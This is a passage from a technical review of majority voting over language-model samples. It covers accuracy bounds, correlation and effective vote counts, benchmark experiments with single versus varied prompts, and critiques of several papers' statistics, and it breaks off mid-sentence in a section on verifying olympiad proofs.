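The two bounds never differ by more than 0.125, and each is exact for some test set. In the running example, μ is 0.625 and ν is 0.421, so the bounds on three-vote accuracy are 0.643 and 0.696, and the true value is 0.661.

The lower bound guarantees that three votes beat one if pairs of samples with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. Moving from one vote to three also cannot raise or lower accuracy by more than half the share of pairs with exactly one right answer.

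Liu tried this on two yes-or-no tasks. In QNLI the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing. Three small models answered 8,192 examples of each task five times at temperatures of 0.2, 1 and 2. In the selected QQP results below, the correlation is between the correctness of two samples on the same question, (ν − μ²)/(μ(1 − μ)), and the gain is in percentage points.

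| Model and temperature | Single-sample accuracy | Correlation | Gain from five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, 0.2 | 65.3% | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 1 | 62.2% | 0.43 | +1.92 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, 2 | 60.2% | 0.23 | +2.57 |
| Phi-4-mini, 2 | 71.0% | 0.70 | +0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 0.2 | 81.2% | 0.97 | +0.02 |

Qwen had the highest single-sample accuracy and gained almost nothing from voting, because it nearly always repeated its answer. On QNLI at temperature 0.2, its first two samples differed in correctness on only 51 of the 8,192 examples. Liu could rule out a gain of half a point from three or five votes using only those two samples. Llama gained most at temperature 2, but the higher temperature lowered its accuracy by more than voting raised it. Its five-vote accuracy was about 62.7%, below the 65.3% of a single sample at temperature 0.2.

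Rankings can also change with the number of votes. On QNLI, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2 was 0.86 points behind Llama at temperature 0.2 with a single sample, but 1.04 points ahead after five votes.

Two further experiments tested the guaranteed gain on fresh examples. In the first, Llama answered longer QQP questions at temperature 2. In the second, Phi-4-mini answered QNLI questions, with one of eight wordings chosen at random for each sample. From two samples on each of 6,144 draws, Liu concluded with 95% joint confidence that three votes would raise accuracy by at least 0.70 and 0.72 points, respectively. When a third sample was taken on 1,024 of the draws, the measured gains were 3.22 and 4.65 points.

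The gains in the second result are relative to a single sample under the same mixture of wordings, so they don't show that varied wording is better than the direct question. Three votes with varied wordings scored 81.15%, while a single sample with the direct question scored 84.28% on the same examples. Single samples had more errors under the mixture, and voting did not make up the whole difference.

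Two samples per problem can also be too few to show whether voting helps. On 496 school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-14B was right on 91.9% of single samples, and the right answer had a majority of nine votes on 92.7% of problems. Using only the first two samples, the nine-vote figure could be anything from 85.3% to 96.6%. All of these bounds assume independent samples. When Liu deliberately broke this assumption by using each response three times, the first two samples always agreed, and the calculation wrongly gave a single value instead of a range.

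### What no fixed number of repeats can reveal

Even with unlimited questions, two samples per question only loosely constrain the accuracy of large votes. In the running example, they are compatible with any limiting accuracy from 0.34 to 1. In a second test set, 17.9% of the questions are always answered correctly and the other 82.1% have a success rate of 0.543. This set has the same μ and ν as the first, so two samples per question give the same proportions of right and wrong pairs in both. Yet every question in the second set has a success rate above one half, so its accuracy tends to 1 as votes are added, while that of the first tends to 0.50. With three votes, however, the first set scores higher, at 0.661 against 0.643.

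A third sample would distinguish these two sets, but other pairs would still look identical. Liu proves that this is true for any number of samples per question. With J samples per question, an evaluator can learn the accuracy of every odd-sized vote up to J. For any larger vote, some pair of test sets would give identical results over J samples, yet the added votes would affect their accuracy differently. Adding questions reduces the statistical error in the J-sample measurements but does not remove this ambiguity.

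The accuracy of a very large vote is hard to predict when some questions have a success rate q very close to one half. If q is 0.501 on every question, a vote over 101 samples is right about 50.8% of the time, even though accuracy approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. With q at 0.499, the vote is right about 49.2% of the time and the limit is 0. Predicting the result of a very large vote therefore requires an assumption about how many questions have success rates near one half. If no success rate is within 0.1 of one half, accuracy with 201 samples is within 0.02 of its limit.

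### The effective number of votes

Many papers summarise the dependence between votes in one number, which they take from survey statistics. People in the same household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing ten of them yields less information than interviewing ten strangers. If n votes each have the same chance p of being right, and any two have correlation r, the variance of the share of right votes is:

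p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

Independent votes would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The correlated votes are therefore as informative about p as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this approaches 1/r. With r = 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten independent ones.

The meaning of r depends on where the correlation comes from. Within-question correlation measures whether two samples on one given question tend to be right or wrong together beyond what its success rate explains. For independent samples from one prompt it is zero in theory and, as Bay and Yearick found, almost zero in practice. Between-question correlation comes from differences in difficulty. If someone picks a question at random and sees a right answer, the question is probably an easy one, so a second sample is more likely to be right too. Bay and Yearick combine the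 two as:

r = r_between + (1 − r_between) × r_within

In public records of Llama 3 models answering mathematics problems 10,000 times each, they found between-question correlations of 0.41 to 0.61. By the formula, 10,000 samples of one problem are worth about two independent observations of the benchmark average. Suppose we estimate a score from 10,000 samples, with p and r both 0.5. Dividing the samples equally among 100 questions gives a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, while taking one sample from each of 10,000 questions gives 0.5. This comparison assumes that the questions represent a larger pool. If only those 100 questions matter, their differences in difficulty add no error, and more samples keep improving the estimate.

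Within-question correlation can still arise if the samples share something that varies from one run to the next, such as the prompt. Suppose a question has a success rate of 0.9 under one wording and 0.3 under another. If a program picks a wording at random for each vote, the votes are independent with a success rate of 0.6, and the majority of many votes is almost certain to be right. If it instead picks one wording at random and uses it for every vote, the votes have a correlation of 0.375, and the majority is right only half the time. Drawing a new prompt for each vote removes this correlation, but it helps here only because the average success rate is above one half.

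### Why the formula does not predict the winner

The effective number describes how precisely the votes measure an average. Several papers also use it to predict whether the majority will be right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it in a normal approximation of the chance that the majority is correct, and *Cognitive Cells* (2026) treats n correlated voters as a Condorcet jury of the effective size. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses correlation to predict the accuracy of majority votes and checks the predictions against experiments.

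The two test sets that look identical after two samples show that the normal approximation can give the wrong limit. Both have a mean accuracy of 0.625 and a correlation of 0.131, so they have the same effective number at every size of vote, with a ceiling of 7.7. For both, the approximation gives an accuracy that rises steadily to 0.76, but the real limit is 0.50 for one set and 1 for the other.

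*Odds Law* (2026) proves that, for binary votes that are independent once their common cause is fixed, the chance of a wrong majority tends to the probability that the success rate is below one half as votes are added. In a test set, the common cause is the choice of question. If every success rate is above one half, correlation only slows the approach to perfect accuracy. The effective number does not determine the limit because it depends on how widely the success rates vary, not on which side of one half they fall.

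This also weakens a common argument against voting. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the variance of the vote share never falls to zero when a positive correlation persists, and conclude that adding agents does not guarantee more reliable majorities. That is true, but a variance above zero does not show that majorities will fail. In the second test set, the variance levels off at 0.031 while the accuracy of the vote rises to 1.

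*Cognitive Cells* treats its formula as a lower bound on voting accuracy for open-ended tasks, where wrong votes are split among different answers and the right answer can win without a majority. The accuracy it measured was higher than the formula predicted. On binary questions, all wrong votes go to the same answer, and the prediction can be too high, as it is for the first test set.

Predicting the majority's accuracy from the mean and the correlation requires an assumption about how the success rates are distributed. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which examines trading signals from language models, assumes a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and derives an exact formula for three votes. In this formula, accuracy falls as correlation rises whenever the average voter is right more than half the time. For the two test sets the formula gives 0.664, close to the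 true 0.661 and 0.643, so the assumption does little harm when the vote is small. In the paper's own data, where the correlation was 0.96, the majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas a majority of three independent votes would have been right 64.9% of the time. The paper presents its formula as a guide to the direction of the effect and does not test the assumption.

Panels of different models need the same care. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same items at temperature zero and calculated the correlation between their errors across items. Bay and Yearick put the average at about 0.39, which makes nine votes worth about two. Part of this correlation may come from items that are hard for every model, and part from models choosing the same wrong label for other reasons. A single correlation cannot separate the two or show how many items the wrong label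 wins on. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) states that the formula describes averaging standardised errors, and scores the majority vote separately.

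## Experiments and recorded samples: one prompt asked many times

To measure how much accuracy a vote over one prompt adds on real tests, and after how many samples the gains stop, some researchers run votes of several sizes and compare their accuracy. Others record hundreds or thousands of answers to each question and use them to calculate what a vote of any size would have returned.

### The experiments of 2022

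Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency on models that are now obsolete: Google's UL2 (20 billion parameters), LaMDA (137 billion) and PaLM (540 billion), and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 and averaged the results of ten runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent under greedy decoding and after the vote. GSM8K is the school arithmetic benchmark from the earlier examples. AQuA has multiple-choice algebra problems, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and ARC-challenge has school science questions.

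| Model | GSM8K | AQuA | StrategyQA | ARC-challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 4.1 → 7.3 | 23.6 → 26.9 | 53.3 → 54.9 | 42.9 → 49.5 |
| LaMDA | 17.1 → 27.7 | 17.7 → 26.8 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 55.1 → 59.8 |
| PaLM | 56.5 → 74.4 | 35.8 → 48.3 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 85.2 → 88.7 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6 → 23.4 | 18.9 → 25.6 | 56.7 → 61.7 | 43.1 → 53.7 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 → 78.0 | 39.8 → 52.0 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 83.6 → 87.5 |

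The vote improved every model's results on all four benchmarks, but it could not give a model an ability it lacked. On a task that required joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored zero with and without the vote, and LaMDA stayed at 8.2%. Most of the gains came from the first samples. Wang and colleagues compared votes over 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples and advised users to start with 5 or 10.

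The gain from voting depends on the baseline. The table compares the vote with greedy decoding, which can be more accurate than a random sample. On AQuA, UL2 scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, 19.7% with one sample and 25.3% with a vote over ten samples. The vote gained 5.6 percentage points over a single sample but only 1.7 over greedy decoding.

### Newer models on questions they mostly get right

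Newer models answer many of the older benchmarks almost perfectly, so voting has few errors left to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models with 3 to 20 samples per question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose up to about 10 samples and fell slightly beyond 15. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15.

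These differences amount to very few questions. Loo tested Flash-Lite on 250 rows of data, so a gain of 0.4 points is one question. Loo also had a second model read the samples and pick the most consistent answer, instead of counting votes, and another model judged whether that answer was correct.

Loo attributes the decline to occasional wrong samples on easy problems. When the right answer is clearly ahead, extra votes in a plain count make it more likely to win, so this explanation would have to involve the model that picked the answers. The decline could also have come from questions whose most common answer was wrong, or from chance.

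*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used a literal vote and more questions. The LSAT is the admission test for American law schools, and its questions have five options. Each model gave five answers to each of 1,037 questions from past tests. The table shows the scores for the first of the five answers, for the vote, and for a separate run with one answer per question.

| Model | First of five | Vote of five | Separate single run | All five agree |
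|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.1% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 94.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 98.4% | 97.2% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.9% | 68.9% | 63.2% | 44.6% |

The two small models at the bottom gained 4 to 5 points over their first answers, and the large ones gained less than 2. For the top four models, the vote beat the separate single run by 0.2 points at most, so the apparent gain depends heavily on which single answer is the baseline.

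A small gain in accuracy can still remove a large share of the errors. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on 28 questions, and the vote corrected 18 of them without making any right answer wrong. With the small models, the vote corrected some answers but made others wrong. For the 7B model, it corrected 98 answers and made 58 right answers wrong.

### Harder questions

Harder tests leave more errors to correct, but they also contain more questions on which the most common answer is wrong. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models without reasoning training, then estimated the accuracy of smaller votes by averaging over random subsets of those samples.

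Voting over 64 samples raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. Yet it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The average can rise while most questions get worse because the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. If a model is right 30% of the time on a question, voting can lower its accuracy there by at most 30 points but can raise it by up to 70. Qwen's accuracy fell by 47 points on its worst question and rose by as much as 66 points on a few others.

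The choice of questions affects even whether voting raises or lowers the score. Bahuguna had set aside 151 of the 198 questions as a confirmatory test. On those, Qwen scored 31.8% both with one sample and with 64.

Reasoning models make fewer errors, which changes what voting can correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect of reasoning with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. Both modes use the same learned parameters, so differences in training cannot explain differences between their results. Althoubi tested both modes on five benchmarks, with eight samples per question, and added four models from other families.

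With reasoning on, two wrong samples on the same question were more likely to give the same answer. This probability rose in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark, including from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH-500. Matching errors are harder to outvote, but reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

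On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one added 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. The reasoning models gained less because they had far fewer errors to remove; voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'. Small gains on easy tests therefore do not show that voting fails for reasoning models in general.

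### The selection gap

In June 2026, Bay and Yearick re-analysed two public logs of repeated answers from Llama models that were already old and small by then. The first log contains 10,000 samples for each of a set of GSM8K problems. Llama-3-8B was right on 77% of single samples and 87% of votes. Coverage was 100%, meaning that every problem had at least one right sample, so on about an eighth of the problems the right answer appeared but lost the vote. The larger Llama-3-70B was right on 93% of single samples and 97% of votes, also with 100% coverage.

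The second log contains 256 samples from Llama-3.2-1B, a much weaker model, for each problem in MATH-500. Single samples were right about 27% of the time. The vote's accuracy reached 45% at about 64 samples and then stayed almost flat, as expected once the most common answer to most questions stops changing. Coverage kept rising to 88%, which left a selection gap of 43 points.

As mentioned earlier, the right answer got more than half the votes on only 20% of these problems. On another 25%, it won without a majority because the errors were scattered over many answers, as they can be when a problem has no fixed options. The median problem had an effective number of about 13 answers, meaning two samples agreed as often as if the model chose among 13 equally likely answers.

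The gap persists in newer models. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, November 2026) reports results for three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 16 samples for each of 150 problems from five mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026.

| Models and problems | Samples | Vote | Coverage | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 87% | 100% | 13 points |
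| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 97% | 100% | 3 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 45% | 88% | 43 points |
| Three reasoning models, recent contests | 16 | 78.4% | 87.7% | 9.3 points |

The rows are not directly comparable, because coverage rises with the number of samples. In the last row, the right answer was among the 16 samples in 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong. In the other 57%, even a perfect selector would have failed.

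Ma and Zhang also tested whether more answers from the same model could correct the vote. They drew eight further responses and replaced the original winner only if at least five, six, seven or eight of them agreed on a different answer. This changed few results at thresholds of five and six, and none at seven and eight. The new responses usually confirmed the original vote when it was right, but usually failed to agree on any answer when it was wrong. Many of the remaining errors therefore came from problems on which the model could not reliably reach any answer, unlike the firm misconceptions on the LSAT, where the large models tended to repeat the same wrong option.

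Having the same model write programs, and then running them, worked better. When six of the eight programs had to agree, this method corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no correct votes wrong. The experiment changed the model's task and also added a step that ran the programs, so it cannot show which change produced the gain.

Coverage can exaggerate what a model can solve. Random guessing would produce the right answer to almost every four-option question at least once in 64 attempts. Lucky guesses also occur on open-answer questions. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested a small Qwen3 model on problems from AIME, an American school contest whose answers are whole numbers. When they increased the number of samples from 1,024 to 13,312, the model gave right answers to some additional problems. They did not count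 these problems as solved because GPT-5, acting as a judge, found the reasoning behind the answers invalid.

### Weighting votes by probability

Because a right answer often gets fewer votes than a wrong one, researchers have tried giving more weight to samples that look reliable. Wang and colleagues weighted each PaLM sample by the probability that the model assigned to the whole response. When they adjusted this probability for length, the weights were nearly equal for all samples, so weighting made almost no difference. When they used the raw probability, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.4% to 59.9%.

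The large loss has a simple mathematical explanation. Suppose a program samples directly from the model's distribution. More probable chains of reasoning already appear more often, so weighting each one by its probability counts that probability twice. The expected score for answer a, per sample, is:

Σᵣ P(r, a | x)²

Squaring favours an answer that one very probable chain reaches over an answer that many moderately probable chains reach, which works against the idea behind self-consistency.

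In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested whether more probable answers are more often right, using Qwen and Olmo models on six benchmarks. Across different questions, they usually were. Among 32 answers to the same question, the relationship was negative as often as positive, and only MATH-500 showed a positive average. Voting chooses between answers to one question, so a signal that mainly separates easy questions from hard ones helps little. In tests of Qwen3 models on three benchmarks, probability-weighted votes often did worse than plain counts.

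Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes, including some based on response length and on the model's assessment of its own answer. He tested each method on eight model configurations and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations showed a significant improvement over plain counting. The weighted vote and the plain count chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. With reasoning off, one Qwen3 model was more likely to be right when it gave its final answer a high probability, but with reasoning on it was less likely to be right.

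The winning answer's share of the votes is a more useful signal, but its reliability varies. Wang and colleagues found that strong agreement went with high accuracy on GSM8K. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on GPQA Diamond and AIME problems, with 50 samples in each vote. Accuracy rose with agreement for every model, but the correlation was weak to moderate. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the winning answer was wrong in 48% of those.

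The data came from 53 participants in a university course, who wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with one fixed prompt and recorded versions. GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. On average, 89% of its answers to a question matched its most common answer, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 mini, but each model's most common answer was right on 48% of the questions.

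### Whether a better vote means better reasoning

A vote selects one of the answers the model has already produced, so it can raise accuracy without improving the reasoning behind them. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, asked whether voting over more samples goes with more faithful reasoning, meaning written reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer.

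The experiment used 100 GSM8K problems and took votes over 1, 5 and 20 samples. For each chain of reasoning, Mehta also asked the model for only the final number, at temperature zero. The chain counted as faithful if its answer differed from this direct answer, on the theory that the written steps must have mattered.

| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 samples | Faithfulness with 1, 5 and 20 samples |
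|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

The data do not support Mehta's conclusion that voting makes Claude "overthink" and so become more faithful and less accurate. The model generates each chain separately from the same prompt, with no information about how many others the experimenter will draw, so average faithfulness per chain should be about the same for 1, 5 and 20 samples. A jump from 0.27 to 0.89 points to a fault in the measurement.

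The accuracy figures have problems too. No whole number of right answers out of 100 gives 74.3%, so some results were probably missing. GPT-5.2 scored 78% with one sample, no better than the 78.0% GPT-3 scored with a vote in 2022. The limit of 1,024 tokens per response may have cut off some answers, or the extraction program may have misread them. The only statistically significant change in accuracy was GPT-5.2's gain with five samples.

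The test of faithfulness is also weak. A model counts as unfaithful if it solves an easy problem correctly both with and without written steps. The test also counts a chain as faithful if it goes wrong where the model's direct answer was correct. A better experiment would check whether chains that end in the winning answer contain fewer invalid steps than other chains.

### Temperature and the choice of prompt

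Liu's experiments with Llama showed that raising the temperature can increase the gain from voting but lower the final accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that PaLM's voting accuracy on GSM8K changed little across the temperatures they tried.

Wu and colleagues measured how temperature affects coverage. They drew 1,024 samples per question from four small Qwen3 models at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1. Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature, but some hard questions had right answers only at certain temperatures. Combining samples from all temperatures raised coverage by an average of 7.3 points compared with 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.6. The combination used about 12 times as many samples, but for one model on one benchmark, they showed that a similar increase in samples at a single temperature solved no further questions.

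This matters much more for best-of-N than for voting. In one of their examples, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. Even this difference may be luck, because if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a run of 1,024 samples would contain no right answer about 13.5% of the time.

Recorded samples from one prompt can show when more votes stop improving accuracy, but not whether another prompt would have done better. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that the prompt affects the accuracy voting can reach. With eight worked examples in the prompt, PaLM reached 74.4% on GSM8K with voting. With only an instruction to reason step by step, voting raised its accuracy from 43.0% to 69.2%, a larger gain than with the worked examples but a lower final accuracy. LaMDA reached 27.7% with correct worked examples, 23.4% when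 the examples contained mistakes, and only 6.5% when they used equations instead of prose.

Each of those votes repeated a single prompt, so the comparison does not show what a mixture of prompts would achieve. Bay and Yearick propose testing this directly on at least 200 problems, with at least 256 samples each under several temperatures and degrees of prompt variety. They predict that accuracy will level off at a higher value in settings with more varied answers, but they leave the experiment to later work.

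## Controlled comparisons: different prompts against the same prompt repeated

A fair test of prompt variety compares N prompts used once each with one prompt used N times, keeping the model, temperature and voting rule the same. If eight varied prompts were compared with a single answer instead, any gain might come from voting over eight answers rather than from varying the prompts.

The result also depends on which prompt the experimenter repeats. For someone who cannot tell which prompt is best, the right comparison is the average result from repeating each prompt separately. Beating the best of these prompts is a harder test. Some methods also need extra calls to write the prompts, or labelled questions to choose them, and a full budget includes both.

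### Mixing untested prompts

*Paraphrase and Solve* (2024) uses an early design that fixes the total number of answers at N. A model writes K paraphrases of a mathematics problem and answers each one N/K times, and the most common of the N answers is chosen as the final answer. Raising K therefore adds more wordings of the problem without adding answers, although the model also has to write the paraphrases.

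Hu, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Dipper*, compared votes over seven answers from Qwen2-Math-1.5B, a small model trained for mathematics, on 480 competition problems. When each answer came from a different general instruction, such as "Answer this question as a scientist would," the vote scored 57.31%. When all seven answers came from the same instruction, the vote scored 56.55%, averaged over the seven instructions. With no added instruction, it scored 55.76%. The lead over repeated instructions is fewer than four problems, so it is weak evidence that varying the instructions helps.

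The full Dipper method also chooses the prompts. GPT-4o writes 200 candidate instructions, and the small model tries each of them on 20 labelled problems. A separate model turns each instruction into a vector, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Starting from the most accurate prompt, the method repeatedly adds the prompt that gives the highest value of:

log det(RRᵀ) + α Σᵢ uᵢ

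The rows of R are the vectors of the chosen prompts, and uᵢ is the accuracy of prompt i on the labelled problems. The determinant is the square of the volume that the vectors span, so it is large when the prompts differ in meaning and close to zero when two of them are nearly the same. The constant α sets the weight of accuracy relative to variety. The score best predicted the accuracy of a set of prompts at intermediate values of α, and did less well when it ignored the accuracy of the individual prompts or gave it too much weight.

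Voting over prompts chosen this way beat both same-prompt votes of equal size and votes over the prompts with the highest measured accuracy. But each prompt's accuracy was measured on only 20 problems. For a prompt that is right half the time, that gives a standard error of 11 percentage points, so luck explains much of why the top scorers among 200 candidates ranked highest. The prompt for the same-prompt vote was also not chosen by a comparable search, so a worse prompt may explain some of that vote's lower accuracy.

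*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* reports the broadest equal-budget test, comparing eight prompt templates with eight samples from one prompt on five open models and 12 benchmarks. The templates describe different approaches, such as algebra and estimation for mathematics problems. Using different templates lowered the correlation between the correctness of two votes, measured across questions, in 55 of the 60 combinations of model and benchmark, by 16% on average. But voting accuracy changed only slightly, with both gains and losses.

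A 16% fall in correlation adds little to the effective number of votes. With one prompt, Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of about 0.59 on school arithmetic, which makes eight votes worth about 1.55 independent ones. Lowering the correlation to 0.50 would raise that to about 1.78. The effective number also does not determine which answer wins.

Varying the prompt can even create a shared error. The largest increase in correlation, 90%, came from a 0.5-billion-parameter model on WinoGrande, a test with two options per question. The templates pushed the model towards option B, which it chose 77% of the time, although the right answers were evenly split between the two options.

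This experiment gave full credit only when more than half of the eight answers were right, and half credit for a tie. It therefore could not show whether varied prompts scatter the wrong votes enough for the right answer to win without a majority.

### Four strategies on olympiad problems

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested prompt variety in AIMO 3, a competition in which programs solve 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 99,999. The paper's program ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, up to eight times on each problem at a temperature of 1.

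The original prompt told the model to explore several approaches, plan a solution, carry it out and check it. Nitarach wrote three alternatives. One told the model to start with small cases and look for a pattern, another to work backwards from the constraints on the answer, and the third to classify the problem and apply the standard techniques for its type.

| Attempts at each problem | Runs | Problems solved, out of 50 |
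|---|---|---|
| 8 original | 21 | 39.3 on average, from 34 to 42 |
| 5 original, 1 small cases, 1 backwards, 1 classify | 1 | 40 |
| 3 original, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 1 | 40 |
| 2 of each | 1 | 38 |
| 8 small cases | 1 | 37 |
| 8 backwards | 1 | 39 |
| 8 classify | 1 | 36 |

The data do not support Nitarach's conclusion that more variety steadily lowers the score. Two of the three mixes scored above the original prompt's average. Each mix was run only once, and repeated runs of the original prompt had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems. Of the original prompt's 21 runs, ten scored 40 or more and four scored 38 or less, so all three mixes had scores that were ordinary for that prompt.

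Together, the three mixes averaged 39.3, the same as the baseline. If their scores vary from run to run as much as the baseline's, the true average effect of mixing could range from a loss of about two problems to a gain of about two. The experiment found no gain from mixing, but it was too small to establish harm.

A further test lowered the temperature to 0.5. Repeated samples from one prompt should then differ less, so varied prompts could add more. The original prompt solved 38 problems and the equal mix solved 36. This difference is also inconclusive, because each was run only once and two runs of the same setup would typically differ by about as much.

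There is better evidence that the alternative prompts were weaker when used alone. Besides the three in the table, Nitarach tried a prompt to start by writing code, which solved 41, 38 and 34 problems in three runs, and a prompt to write equations first, which solved 39. The seven runs of these five prompts average 37.7 problems solved, 1.6 fewer than the original prompt. The original was also much longer and gave more guidance on checking the answer, so the difference may not come from the strategies themselves.

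Two details of the program may also have affected the comparison. It cancelled the remaining attempts once four agreed on an answer, and it gave more weight to attempts in which the model's token probabilities were more concentrated. A prompt that led to quick or confident answers could therefore influence the result more than its share of the eight attempts would suggest.

### A correlation estimate that ignores the votes

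Nitarach explains the lack of improvement by arguing that the high temperature had already removed the correlation between attempts, which left nothing for varied prompts to remove. The evidence is an estimate of the correlation on each problem. If v of N votes are right and p = v/N, the estimate is:

ρ̂ = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

The first term is the share of pairs in which both votes are right, and p² is the share expected from independent votes. The formula is undefined when all votes are right or all are wrong. On the other problems, all 19 estimates were negative, which Nitarach takes as proof that there was no correlation for varied prompts to reduce.

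In fact, the formula gives the same negative value however many votes are right. Substituting v/N for p in the numerator gives:

v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − v²/N² = −(v/N)(1 − v/N) / (N − 1) = −p(1 − p) / (N − 1)

Dividing by p(1 − p) leaves −1/(N − 1). For example, if six of eight votes are right, the share of pairs with two right votes is 30/56, p² is 0.5625, and the estimate is −0.143. If two of the eight are right, the share is 2/56, p² is 0.0625, and the estimate is again −0.143.

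Every value in the paper matches this result:

| Number of votes, N | −1/(N − 1) | Estimates in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.500 | −0.500, eleven times |
| 5 | −0.250 | −0.250, once |
| 7 | −0.167 | −0.167, twice |
| 8 | −0.143 | −0.143, twice |
| 11 | −0.100 | −0.100, once |
| 16 | −0.067 | −0.067, twice |

The programs normally made 3, 8 or 16 attempts, so the values for 5, 7 and 11 votes probably come from problems on which some attempts gave no answer. Nitarach recognises that three votes can only give −0.500 and that these cases give no information about the size of the correlation. The same objection applies to every other number of votes.

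The error comes from calculating p from the same votes as the pairs. After one right vote is set aside, right votes make up a smaller share of the rest, so two different votes are always both right slightly less often than p² suggests. A useful estimate needs p from elsewhere, such as an average over many problems. *Diversity Combining* pools problems in this way to get its correlation of 0.59 on school arithmetic, but that is a between-question correlation, and Nitarach wanted the within-question one.

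Nitarach also says that wrong answers scattered over many values. This may be true, but the formula cannot show it because it counts only correct votes. The competition scores remain valid because they do not depend on the formula. It is still unclear whether high temperature had made varied prompts redundant.

### Tuned prompts for judging proofs

The strongest equal-budget result in favour of varied prompts comes from a task with two possible answers. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether proofs of olympiad problems were correct and compared the verdicts with those of human graders. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A model that accepts every proof scores 50%.

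The smaller open models in the study were biased towards accepting proofs. On average, they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, while their rate of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a model repeated a flawed step and approved it, and sometimes it filled in a missing argument itself without reporting the gap.

Naik and colleagues used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to search for prompts that would counter these habits. One prompt it found told the model to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needed repairs. The search used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and 200 labelled proofs, of which 140 were flawed. It produced 12 prompts, and for nearly all of the flawed proofs, at least one prompt led the model to the error. With the strictest prompt alone, the model found the error in 108 of the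 140.

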